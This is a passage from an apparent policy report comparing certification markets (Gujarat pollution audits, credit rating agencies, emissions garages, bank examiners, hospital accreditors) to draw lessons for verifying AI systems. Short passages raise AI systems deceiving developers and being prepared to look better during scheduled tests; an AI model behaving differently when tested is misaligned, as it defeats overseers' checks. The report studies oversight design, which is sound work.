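The trial tested the four changes as a package because there were too few plants to test each one separately, but it offers some clues about two of them. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. The researchers did not randomize the timing, however, so something else that season could have contributed. Tentative evidence also suggests that re-checks had an effect of their own, since auditors reported more accurately on control plants soon after a re-check at one of their clients.

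Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little. The trial paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more per plant than the usual price, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more. An auditor who expected no re-check would have earned more by keeping the extra money and continuing to invent readings. With assignment alone, a plant can still bribe the auditor it is given. Re-checks without assignment leave auditors competing for clients who value leniency. Duflo and colleagues therefore regard the changes as complementary. This is plausible, but the trial could not test it.

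Of the four choices that governments face, the trial changed who selected the auditor and who paid, and left the standard and the number of certifiers alone. Forty-two audit firms worked at these plants in the first year and 34 in the second. The Gujarat trial therefore can't show whether a single audit body would have done better or worse. It does show that a market with dozens of auditors can produce mostly honest reports once clients neither choose nor pay them, which considerably weakens the argument that preventing certificate shopping requires a single body.

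Duflo and colleagues offer only an opinion on the number of certifiers. They expect reputation to give auditors better incentives in concentrated markets, much as Strausz's model predicts, but add that recent American experience suggests even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

### A laboratory market with four sellers

In a laboratory, researchers can vary one condition at a time. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, studied markets in which the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as a car mechanic does. Their 936 student participants traded in groups of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds.

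In each round a customer had either a minor or a serious problem, with equal probability, and did not know which. The seller posted prices for a cheap treatment and an expensive one. If the customer agreed to trade, the seller learned the problem and chose the treatment and the charge. The expensive treatment cured either problem, but the cheap one cured only the minor problem. A cure was worth 10 points to the customer. The expensive treatment cost the seller 6 points and the cheap one cost 2, so a seller could save 4 points by giving the cheap treatment to someone with a serious problem.

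The experiment tested every combination of four conditions, which made 16 markets. Under liability, sellers had to provide a treatment that worked. Under verifiability, they could charge only for the treatment they had provided. Under reputation, customers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before. Under competition, customers saw all four sellers' prices and picked a seller; without competition, a computer matched each customer with a seller at random. The table gives the results for seven markets.

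| Conditions in force | Customers who traded | Serious problems left uncured | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Verifiability and competition | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Liability | 82% | None | 84% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | None | 92% |

Competition lowered prices by about two points and persuaded more customers to trade, but it did not make sellers more honest. Uncured problems rose from 53% to 73%, but the increase was not statistically significant, so there is no firm evidence that competition made sellers worse either. Competition clearly raised overall gains only where sellers also had to charge for what they provided, and liability had a far larger effect than any other factor.

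Every market had four sellers, so this experiment did not vary their number any more than the Gujarat trial did. It compared choosing a seller with being assigned one. Under random assignment with no other safeguard, sellers left more than half of the serious problems uncured, which supports the view that assignment needs checks to go with it. (The comparison is loose, because these sellers set their own prices and customers could refuse to trade.)

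The customers who chose and paid the sellers in this experiment wanted good work, whereas a certifier's client often just wants a pass. Competition among certifiers is therefore even less likely to improve quality unless somebody else can detect and punish bad work. In an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, customers always found out when a seller had cheated them. Reputation made that market more efficient, and competition improved it further. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation had weaker effects in their markets because cheating could go undetected.

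A direct test of the effect of the number of certifiers would vary only whether one, two or four shared the work, and keep the rules on who selects and pays them fixed. Statistical studies of a new competitor entering an established market come closer to this than either experiment does.

### When there is nothing to re-measure

Gujarat's remedy relied on a cheap second measurement. The colleges took measurements at the same outlet as the auditors, using the same methods, a few days later, so a large and repeated difference was good evidence of a false report. Collecting and analysing a plant's samples for a full audit cost about $400. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of model access, a thousand times as much, although an incident investigation is more demanding than a routine test.

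Many safety judgements cannot be checked by taking a second reading. If one team concludes that an AI system is unlikely to deceive its developers and another team disagrees, both may be honest. Paying the first team for accuracy would then mean paying it to agree with the second, and verifiers would learn to predict each other's opinions. The laboratory result on liability has a similar limit, because the software prevented sellers from providing an inadequate treatment, whereas a court would have to establish that a certifier's verdict was wrong when it was given.

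Other parts of a verifier's work are easier to re-check. A second team can rerun the same test on the same version of a model, or confirm that the verifier ran the tests it reported. Such checks would catch the crudest failure in Gujarat, where auditors were apparently reporting measurements they had never taken. Re-checks should also be unannounced. Gujarat's plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their pollution controls properly that day. A developer could likewise prepare a model for a scheduled test.

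Spot checks also work better on certifiers with many clients. In Gujarat, the colleges re-checked only one reading in five. At that rate, if an auditor invents one reading at each of 15 plants, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them will be re-checked. If a verifier reports one false result for each of two clients, the chance is only 36%. In a sector as small as frontier AI, a supervisor would probably have to re-check nearly everything it could.

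Random assignment would also need adjusting, because a new auditor has to learn how a complicated client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning is expensive, but a longer assignment also gives the auditor more time to grow close to the client.

### What India kept

Gujarat adopted the cheaper parts of the reform, random assignment and fixed fees, but not independent re-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the trial, reports that the board's leaders approved all three measures in 2012 but then needed the High Court's permission, which came in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. By 2019 the board had still not introduced on-site re-checks, and its officials were reading the audit reports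 themselves instead. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable".

J-PAL describes the same reform more favourably, as a statewide expansion of what the trial had tested. Without re-checks, however, the board has no independent reading to compare with an auditor's, so it can't judge accuracy or pay for it. Neither organization reports whether audits have stayed honest since 2015. If the changes depend on each other, the trial's 80% reduction is a poor guide to how well Gujarat's current system works.

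Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of the scheme, but as of 2019 they had changed nothing and still let firms certify their own compliance. 3ie points out that both states lacked the court order and existing pool of auditors that Gujarat could build on.

The national government has since created its own audit system. It issued the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025 and put the National Productivity Council, an autonomous public body, in charge of certifying auditors and monitoring their work, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*. Auditors receive their projects by random selection, according to SCC Online. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* lists random assignment, pooled fees and re-audits by regulators as things the system will need,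 so the protection may be less firm than it sounds. The scheme is also too new to judge. In December 2026, India Briefing's *India’s Environment Audit Rules* was still explaining to companies how to prepare for it.

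## Statistical studies of competition among certifiers

Most statistical studies of a new certifier entering a market concern credit rating agencies, because their ratings are public, use a common scale and sometimes turn out to be visibly wrong. Several of these studies look at the same three or four agencies, so their results are less independent than the number of papers suggests.

### A third agency in the bond market

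Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American corporate bonds for decades. The company that issues a bond pays for the rating, and investors read it for free. Fitch, an old but much smaller agency, grew quickly from the late 1990s through mergers and new business. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

Becker and Milbourn (2011) noticed in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share of ratings rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006 in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport. If competition affects ratings, S&P and Moody's should have changed their behavior more in real estate than in transport. Becker and Milbourn made this comparison across 24 industries, after removing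 fixed differences between industries and changes common to all of them in a given year.

They found that ratings rose where Fitch's market share grew. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. When they compared each firm only with itself over time and added accounting data, the figure was one firm in nine, and the result was only weakly statistically significant. For individual bonds, the figure was one in 17.

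Ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a large share (31%, the 75th percentile), the link between a bond's rating and the yield investors demanded was about a third weaker than where it had a small share (13%, the 25th percentile). Where Fitch's share was small, firms with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with investment-grade ratings, compared with 2.2 times where its share was large.

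The default comparison is the weakest part of the study, though its results look the most dramatic. It rests on fewer than 200 defaults and doesn't adjust for good and bad years. The published coefficients imply that the default rate of speculative-grade firms fell from roughly 2.4% to 1.0% between the two levels of competition, while that of investment-grade firms rose only from about 0.3% to 0.5%. Lenient rating can't explain the fall, since moving the best speculative-grade firms up to investment grade would leave a worse group behind. A more likely reason is that Fitch was largest in the later years, when fewer firms defaulted. When Becker and Milbourn let the predictive power of ratings vary by year and industry, the estimated effect of competition shrank by about half and was significant only at the 10% level. The result on yields may have the same problem, because investors ask for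 less extra interest on weak bonds in calm years.

The other worry is that Fitch grew where firms were getting healthier anyway, which would raise ratings without any laxity. Against this, Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's borrowing or profits. The bonds that Fitch rated also had slightly lower ratings from S&P and Moody's than other bonds, whereas this explanation predicts higher ones. The effect was larger at heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a good rating. Becker and Milbourn also replaced Fitch's actual share with the share predicted from its position in 1995. This produced larger estimates, but they varied so much that Becker and Milbourn advise trusting only their direction.

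Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) studied the same question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They controlled for unobserved differences between industries in another way and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Together, the two papers are decent evidence that a third agency did not improve corporate bond ratings, and weaker evidence that it made them worse.

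If competition did make ratings worse, certificate shopping was probably not the cause. S&P and Moody's rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't hide a bad rating from either. Becker and Milbourn instead attribute the decline to the agencies' lower future profits, as Strausz's model would predict. A public register of failed attempts would not have helped, because there were no hidden attempts to reveal.

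Their paper also describes a rule change that made a favorable third opinion valuable. Until July 2005, the Lehman bond index classified a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings, so a bond rated investment grade by one and junk by the other counted as junk. The index then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings, so a good rating from Fitch could lift such a bond to investment grade. Fitch's ratings were on average 0.2 steps higher than the other two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. A majority rule guards against one lenient certifier, as the calculations on three certifiers showed, but when two certifiers disagree, the third determines the result.

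### Garages that lose the drivers they fail

Vehicle emissions tests are closer to safety certification than bond ratings are. The state requires the test, a licensed private garage performs it, and the harm from a false pass falls on people who breathe the exhaust. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Their paper, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), reports that garages with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at higher rates.

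The study also found that garages with more competitors were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, so honest inspections put more of their business at risk. Newly opened garages were lenient too, apparently to build up a customer base. Limits on the inspection fee left garages little room to compete on price, which may have made leniency a more important way to attract drivers.

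This is the most direct evidence that clients punish strict certifiers. Its main weakness is that garages choose where to open. Districts with many garages may differ from those with few in the cars residents own or how well they maintain them, and adjusting for vehicle age and type cannot fully remove these differences. Pass rates are also an imperfect measure of leniency, because a garage can raise its pass rate by doing good repairs before the test.

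Outright cheating does happen. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, describe inspectors who retest a marginal car until it appears to pass, or who connect the testing equipment to a cleaner car. In August 2011 the authorities arrested four New York City inspectors and accused them of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for untested vehicles (Automotive Fleet, 2011).

American states have tried most of the possible designs for emissions testing. In a survey of state websites, Pierce and Snyder found that 27 states license several private firms, 11 run their own facilities, one does both, and one licenses a private monopoly. Comparing official pass rates with roadside exhaust measurements in these states would provide better evidence on competition versus a single body than New York's data can. But because only one state licenses a monopoly, the comparison would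 mostly be between private garages and government facilities.

### Two good ratings that were worse than one

In structured finance, a bank pools loans and sells claims on them in tranches, some of which bear losses before others. A rating agency can rate a company's bonds from public accounts, but it can't rate tranches that way. The issuer supplies the data and can withhold them, so it can shop for ratings.

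*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a 2013 study of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs, pools made up of bonds and other debts), distinguishes two ways that competition could inflate a rating. If issuers shop among honest agencies, a tranche with a single AAA rating is suspect, because the other agency may have refused to give one, while two AAA ratings are reassuring. If agencies cater to issuers, an agency inflates its own rating to match a more generous rival's, so the second AAA adds little reassurance.

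Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid more for tranches with both ratings. An agency also raised its ratings above what its own model supported when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. These adjustments predicted later downgrades, so the analysts were not simply correcting for something the models had missed.

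However, issuers decided which deals got two ratings, and the deals that needed two to attract buyers may have been riskier in ways that neither agency measured. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found, by contrast, that tranches with only one rater were more likely to be downgraded, as we would expect if issuers shopped for ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz counted downgrades while Griffin and colleagues counted defaults, so both patterns could be real. But more than 80% of the tranches in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data had two or three raters, and they attribute much of the disaster to statistical models that underestimated how many loans would fail together. Shopping can't have been the main problem if most issuers bought every available rating.

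A government would need different remedies for these failures. Publishing every attempt to get a rating exposes shopping but not catering, because a catering agency never issues the bad rating. Assigning raters to issuers removes the motive for both. Neither remedy helps when every rater uses the same faulty model, and merging the raters into one would not help either.

After the crisis, new agencies entered this market under conditions that should have favored strict agencies. The established agencies had extremely poor reputations, and inflating ratings would have brought in little fee income. In *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, Flynn and Ghent (2018) found that the newcomers nevertheless gave higher ratings than the incumbents. The gap was widest for interest-only tranches, which pay the holder part of the interest on the loans but none of the principal. Flynn and Ghent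 also found that incumbents' ratings rose as newcomers took more of the market for a product, and that they were higher where there was more ratings shopping.

They call the evidence on incumbents' reaction to market share "suggestive". The study also measures how high ratings were, which shows laxity only if later losses prove the ratings wrong. Reports from the market still fit their account. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017), banks avoided Moody's after it asked for more protection against losses on the riskiest commercial-mortgage bonds, and hired raters with easier requirements. Two of the smaller agencies, Kroll and Morningstar, later paid penalties to the Securities and Exchange Commission. National Mortgage News' *Ratings shopping never died in CMBS market now facing crisis* reported that Kroll paid $2 million for failing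 to follow rating standards on commercial-mortgage bonds and similar products.

### Newcomers that were stricter

S&P, which supposedly grew lax when Fitch arrived, was once a newcomer itself, in the market for rating American insurance companies. A.M. Best had been the only agency in that market, and S&P was its first serious rival. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market* that S&P demanded more of an insurer than A.M. Best did for a similar rating, and that the insurers who sought a second rating were better than average within their A.M. Best grade.

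Suppose A.M. Best gives an A to every insurer whose chance of failure is between 0.5% and 1.5%. If insurers are spread evenly across that range, customers treat them all as 1% risks, so an insurer at 0.6% looks riskier than it is. If S&P gives an A only to insurers below 0.9%, those with an A from both agencies have an average risk of 0.7%, and those with an A only from A.M. Best average 1.2%. Customers can now tell the two groups apart, even though A.M. Best has changed nothing. Lizzeri's model of competing certifiers predicts the same thing.

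The finding depends on an estimate of how risky each insurer really was. As Becker and Milbourn point out, Doherty and colleagues used a particular model of what each rating ought to have been, and a different model might rank the insurers differently. A voluntary strict rating also identifies the good firms without stopping a weak insurer from carrying on with its A.M. Best rating alone. That limit matters more for safety than for investment, because in a dangerous industry the weakest firm may do most of the harm.

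Competition from Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors instead of issuers, seems to have improved the ratings of the incumbent, S&P. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in the firm's credit risk, and changes in those ratings carried more information. Xia's explanation is that the second opinion made slow or generous ratings easier to spot.

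Egan-Jones chose which firms to cover and when, so it may have picked firms about which more news was coming out anyway. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer paid* ratings concludes that the issuer-paid agencies improved when tighter regulation threatened their market power. S&P might therefore have improved without Egan-Jones, although the regulatory threat would have to coincide with the start of coverage at each firm to explain all of Xia's result. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their firm, especially where the issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. This would have made the firms easier for S&P to rate even if its analysts worked no harder. Ratings improve either way, but if disclosure caused the improvement, a government might achieve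 as much by requiring firms to disclose as by adding another rater.

### Two examiners at the same bank

In all of these studies, clients choose their certifiers or certifiers choose their clients, which complicates the results. American bank supervision provides a way to avoid this problem. A state-chartered bank has both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under a 1994 law, the two can take turns examining the same bank every 12 or 18 months, with the schedule determining which one examines it next.

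Both supervisors use the CAMELS rating system. Examiners score a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, then give it an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used the rotation to compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank from 1996 to 2010 (*Inconsistent Regulators*, 2014).

Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a 3 or worse, while state examiners made most of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by 0.07 points after a first federal examination and improved by about 0.05 at the next state examination. These averages are small because most examinations leave the rating unchanged, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the effect of a switch between federal and state examiners is about a third of the usual variation in a bank's rating over time. The gap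 was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

Under a federal supervisor, banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns, but they did not lend less. Some began adjusting their books before the federal examiners arrived.

None of this proves that the federal examiners were right. States with relatively lenient supervisors had more bank failures and recovered less from the assets of failed banks, but those states may also have had weaker economies, since local unemployment was the strongest predictor of leniency. Better evidence is that individual banks were more likely to fail later when the gap between the two supervisors' ratings was wider. The main results also come from fairly small and healthy banks, because the rotation excludes the largest banks and covers only those whose last rating was a 1 or 2.

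Banks can't choose their examiner for a given inspection, although they can change their charter, yet state examiners were much more lenient than federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to concern for the local economy and to shortages of money and skilled staff. They found no support for the idea that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. A single national AI verifier would have no competitors, but it could still be lenient for the same reasons if its staff were overstretched or its government worried about losing an industry.

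Before the 1994 law, state and federal supervisors both examined each bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient once the two alternated, because the stricter supervisor was absent half the time. Two verifiers that both examine every AI system would therefore provide stricter oversight than two that alternate, though at twice the cost.

Rotation has the great merit of letting the supervisor measure how strict each certifier is, but in a small industry the measurement is slow. Detecting a gap of a third of a standard deviation with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 140 examinations by each certifier. The banks supplied thousands of examinations, but five AI developers with two examinations a year each would take 28 years to supply enough. A gap three times as wide would take about three years to detect, so a supervisor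 could eventually catch a very lenient certifier this way, but not a moderately lenient one.

### When a new certifier raises standards

Four differences could explain why new certifiers loosened standards in some markets and tightened them in others: who pays the certifier, whether the client gains from a strict verdict, how soon errors are discovered, and whether the newcomer has to build a reputation.

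| Market and study | Who pays | Does the client gain from a strict verdict? | When errors show | Must the newcomer prove itself? | Result of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds, Fitch (Becker and Milbourn) | Issuer | Rarely | After years | Somewhat | Looser, but disputed |
| Vehicle emissions (Bennett and colleagues) | Driver | No | Almost never | No | Looser |
| Structured debt after 2008 (Flynn and Ghent) | Issuer | Rarely | After years | Somewhat | Looser |
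| Insurers, S&P (Doherty and colleagues) | Insurer | Yes, if it is sound | After years | Yes | Stricter newcomer |
| Corporate bonds, Egan-Jones (Xia) | Investor | Usually | After years, though prices move sooner | Yes | More informative incumbent |

Payment gets the most attention in policy debates, but it sorts these cases badly. Insurers paid for S&P's opinion and got a strict one. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of paying produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. (If Egan-Jones had already improved S&P, as Xia believes, a comparison of the two today would understate what investor payment can do.)

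Investors may also want lenient ratings. Many banks and insurers have to hold extra capital against bonds with poor ratings, so a generous rating on a high-yielding bond saves them money. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered a higher yield, and concluded that rules based on ratings create demand for inflated ratings, whoever pays. Chinese rating agencies are piloting an investor-pays model after several top-rated companies defaulted, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025), but it is too early to tell whether ratings have become more accurate.

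The speed of feedback probably matters, but we can't tell from the cases in the table, because errors are slow to appear in all of them. Becker and Milbourn suggest a comparison with the analysts who forecast company earnings. Those analysts make short-term predictions, so their clients soon learn who was wrong, and Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition improved the analysts' work. A corporate bond, by contrast, may get its first rating 10 or 20 years before it matures. Earnings analysts also differ from rating agencies in that their income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faster feedback.

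The remaining two conditions fit the pattern best. S&P had to persuade sound insurers that already had a rating to buy a second one, and a rating as generous as A.M. Best's would have given the insurers' customers no new information. Egan-Jones had to give investors a reason to pay for its opinion when S&P's was free. A new garage in New York needed only a license, because its certificate was worth exactly as much to the driver as one from the strictest garage. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and other explanations are possible. Structured debt fits the pattern less well, because new agencies with no record there needed investors to accept their ratings, and apparently enough investors did.

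Governments can act on both conditions. A law that treats every licensed verifier's pass as equal puts AI verifiers in the same position as the garages. Publishing how each verifier's approved systems later performed would give a strict newcomer a selling point, if someone with money at stake, such as an insurer, reads the record. Some evidence suggests that a private rater can hold firms to more than the law requires when its rating matters to their business. In *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, Basten and Kartasheva (2025) found that A.M. Best now judges insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more strictly than American insurance regulators do, and that its scrutiny led at least some insurers to manage that risk better.

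## Hospital accreditation after the entry of DNV in 2008

For more than forty years, American law gave one hospital accreditor a privilege that its regulator could not withdraw. Congress ended the privilege in July 2008, and DNV, a foreign-owned rival, entered the market that September. Hospital accreditation is therefore a case in which licensed competition replaced something close to a single body. It also concerns safety more directly than bond ratings do, and every competitor has to meet the same federal minimum.

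### A privilege written into the Medicare law

Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. To show that it meets them, a hospital can pass a state agency's inspection, or it can pay an approved private accreditor and gain "deemed status", meaning Medicare treats it as meeting the conditions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2008), which runs the program, describes accreditation as voluntary, but a hospital that takes neither route gets no Medicare money. About three-quarters of hospital organizations choose to pay an accreditor, according to Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*.

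The Medicare law of 1965 authorized the Joint Commission, a private nonprofit, to confer deemed status on hospitals. MDedge's *Joint Commission Now Under CMS Oversight* explains that this authority was automatic and CMS did not oversee it. The Joint Commission was never quite a monopoly, because hospitals could use state inspectors or the American Osteopathic Association, which also had deeming authority. By 2008, though, it accredited 88% of the nation's hospitals, according to AORN's *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority*.

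A supervisor that cannot dismiss a certifier has little power over it, as the calculations on license loss showed. In this case, the statute itself kept Medicare from dismissing the Joint Commission. Harvard Kennedy School's *Joint Commission Memo* reports that the Joint Commission rarely refused or revoked accreditation, even after serious malpractice. The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined how well the Joint Commission found hospitals that broke Medicare's rules, and argued for change in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). Congress changed the law on 15 July 2008 by overriding President Bush's veto of a wider Medicare bill. The Joint Commission then had two years to apply for approval like any other accreditor, as Credentialing Resource Center's *New Medicare law changes Joint Commission deeming authority status* reported.

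CMS now approves accreditors for limited terms. It renewed DNV's approval for four years in 2018, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *CMS grants continued approval to hospital accrediting organization* (2018), and approved the Joint Commission for three years from July 2022 (CMS, 2022). The public takes little part in these decisions. When DNV applied again in 2026, CMS invited public comments and received three (CMS, 2026).

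The 2008 law made it legal to refuse to renew the Joint Commission's approval, but the Joint Commission is so large that this would be practical only if rival accreditors grew. Lam and colleagues counted 2,847 hospitals with the Joint Commission, 490 with other accreditors and 1,063 under state inspection. If the Joint Commission lost its approval and all its hospitals turned to the states, the states' workload would nearly quadruple. The other accreditors would have to grow almost sevenfold to take them instead.

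### What the newcomers offered

DNV Healthcare was the American arm of the Norwegian company Det Norske Veritas. CMS's *Approval of Det Norske Veritas Healthcare, Inc. for Deeming Authority for Hospitals* (2008) took effect on 26 September and ran for four years. DNV was the first new hospital accreditor in more than 30 years, and its president said it wanted "a leadership position", according to HealthLeaders' *Medicare Grants DNV Healthcare Deeming Authority for U.S. Hospitals* (2008). It had already tested its program in American hospitals. HealthBlawg's *DNV new kid on the deeming block* (2008) reports that a couple of dozen held both accreditations at the time.

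A fourth accreditor, the Center for Improvement in Healthcare Quality (CIHQ), won approval in 2011. The remaining one, the Healthcare Facilities Accreditation Program (HFAP), grew out of the osteopaths' work.

DNV inspects hospitals every year, while the Joint Commission inspects them unannounced every 18 to 36 months. DNV also requires hospitals to comply with ISO 9001, an international quality-management standard that factories use too. ISO 9001 covers how an organization documents its procedures, checks its own work and corrects mistakes, but not medical treatment. On paper, DNV therefore required more than the Joint Commission, much as S&P did when it began rating insurers. Hospitals may not have found DNV more demanding, since a yearly visit can be easier to manage than a rush of preparation every third year.

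The accreditors' inspections look similar. Kato and Zikos's *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care* describes a common method called tracing, in which inspectors follow a patient's path through the hospital and check the care at each step. A team often consists of a nurse, a doctor, an administrator and a facility engineer, and usually stays for less than a week.

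Price probably matters more to small hospitals than to large ones. Kato and Zikos call cost a main factor in choosing an accreditor, and cite earlier work that found rural hospitals less likely to use the Joint Commission because of its high fees. Client data from 2018 are consistent with this. The Joint Commission's hospitals averaged 225 beds, DNV's 188 and HFAP's 120. Very small rural hospitals made up 23% of DNV's clients and 11% of the Joint Commission's. These data do not show what each accreditor would charge the same hospital.

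The Joint Commission has lost only a modest share of hospitals to competitors. Of 2,764 general hospitals in the 2018 data, it accredited 84%, DNV 12%, HFAP 4% and CIHQ less than 1%. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) reports a more recent count of 3,781 hospitals with the Joint Commission and 367 with DNV, which gives DNV about 9% of their combined total. The two counts use different lists of hospitals, so the lower percentage does not show that DNV's share has fallen.

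Kato and Zikos recommend a study of hospitals that change accreditor. Without one, Kayfes's count allows a rough estimate of switching. DNV gained 367 hospitals in about 17 years, a net gain of 22 a year, or around 0.5% of the two accreditors' clients. Actual switching must be higher, because some hospitals leave DNV and others move between its rivals. Still, hospitals seem to keep the same accreditor for decades, whereas New York drivers could change garages at every emissions test. When clients switch this rarely, an accreditor has little to lose or gain by being strict.

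### Re-inspecting the inspectors

Medicare has long checked its accreditors through validation surveys. State inspectors visit a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's inspection and look for serious deficiencies. CMS calculates a "disparity rate", the share of sampled inspections in which the accreditor missed a serious deficiency that the state found.

NCHR, a research group that criticizes accreditors' consulting work, cites CMS figures showing that accreditors missed serious problems at 46% of hospitals and 57% of psychiatric hospitals. DNV claims that its rate for acute care hospitals in fiscal year 2018 was 43.5% lower, in relative terms, than its main rival's. If the rival's rate were 46%, DNV's would be 26%, so DNV would still have missed a serious problem at about one hospital in four.

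DNV advertised the result, which supports the idea that publishing certifiers' error rates gives a strict certifier a selling point. DNV has grown slowly, though, so it is less clear whether the result attracted hospitals.

Sample size is one good reason not to rank accreditors by this measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 46% and 26% at the usual 5% significance level, CMS would need to re-inspect about 90 of each accreditor's hospitals. According to PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress*, DNV was responsible for only 286 hospital surveys in fiscal 2019, against the Joint Commission's 2,891, so CMS would have had to repeat nearly a third of DNV's surveys.

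The disparity rate also depends on how many of an accreditor's hospitals have serious deficiencies. Suppose two accreditors each overlook half of the hospitals that have one. If 80% of the first accreditor's hospitals and 40% of the second's have a serious deficiency, the disparity rates are 40% and 20%, although the accreditors are equally good at finding problems. Hospitals choose their accreditor, so there is no reason to expect the two groups to be alike.

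Accreditors can also point out that a hospital's staffing or hygiene may change in 60 days. But PSQH reports that most of the missed deficiencies concerned the physical environment, and a fire barrier rarely goes missing in two months. A stronger objection is that state inspections are an imperfect measure of what accreditors missed. Bank examiners from different agencies reached different conclusions about the same bank, and hospital inspectors may do so too. GAO had already asked CMS in 2004 to change how it measured disparity, according to GAO's follow-up page.

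After setting up a working group in March 2018, CMS began testing a replacement for inspecting hospitals a second time. Observers accompany the accreditor's team and score its skill, knowledge and performance. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), the pilot covered 30 inspections in fiscal 2019, stopped in August 2019 for review and resumed in improved form in fiscal 2024. CMS suspended ordinary validation surveys of acute care hospitals in fiscal 2021 because of the pandemic.

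Direct observation removes the 60-day gap, because observers and inspectors see the same hospital on the same day. But inspectors who know they are being scored will presumably do their best work, so the method can reveal poor training but will tend to miss an accreditor that cuts corners when nobody is watching. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, improved under a system in which they never knew which readings the colleges would repeat.

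### What happened to patients

If one accreditor were much laxer than another, its hospitals might have worse results. Lam and colleagues looked for such a difference in 4.2 million Medicare admissions at 4,400 hospitals in 2014, covering 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. They compared hospitals within the same region and adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for hospitals' size, ownership, location and teaching status.

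| Outcome within 30 days | Joint Commission | Other accreditors | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, medical patients | 10.1% | 10.3% | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.1) |
| Death, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) |
| Readmission, medical patients | 22.4% | 22.4% | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.3) |
| Readmission, surgical patients | 16.0% | 15.8% | 0.1 (−0.8 to 1.0) |

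None of these differences is statistically significant. Patients' ratings were also similar, at 3.1 stars out of five for the Joint Commission's hospitals and 3.2 for the others. But the results do not rule out a difference large enough to matter, since the interval for deaths per 100,000 medical patients runs from about 400 fewer at Joint Commission hospitals to 100 more.

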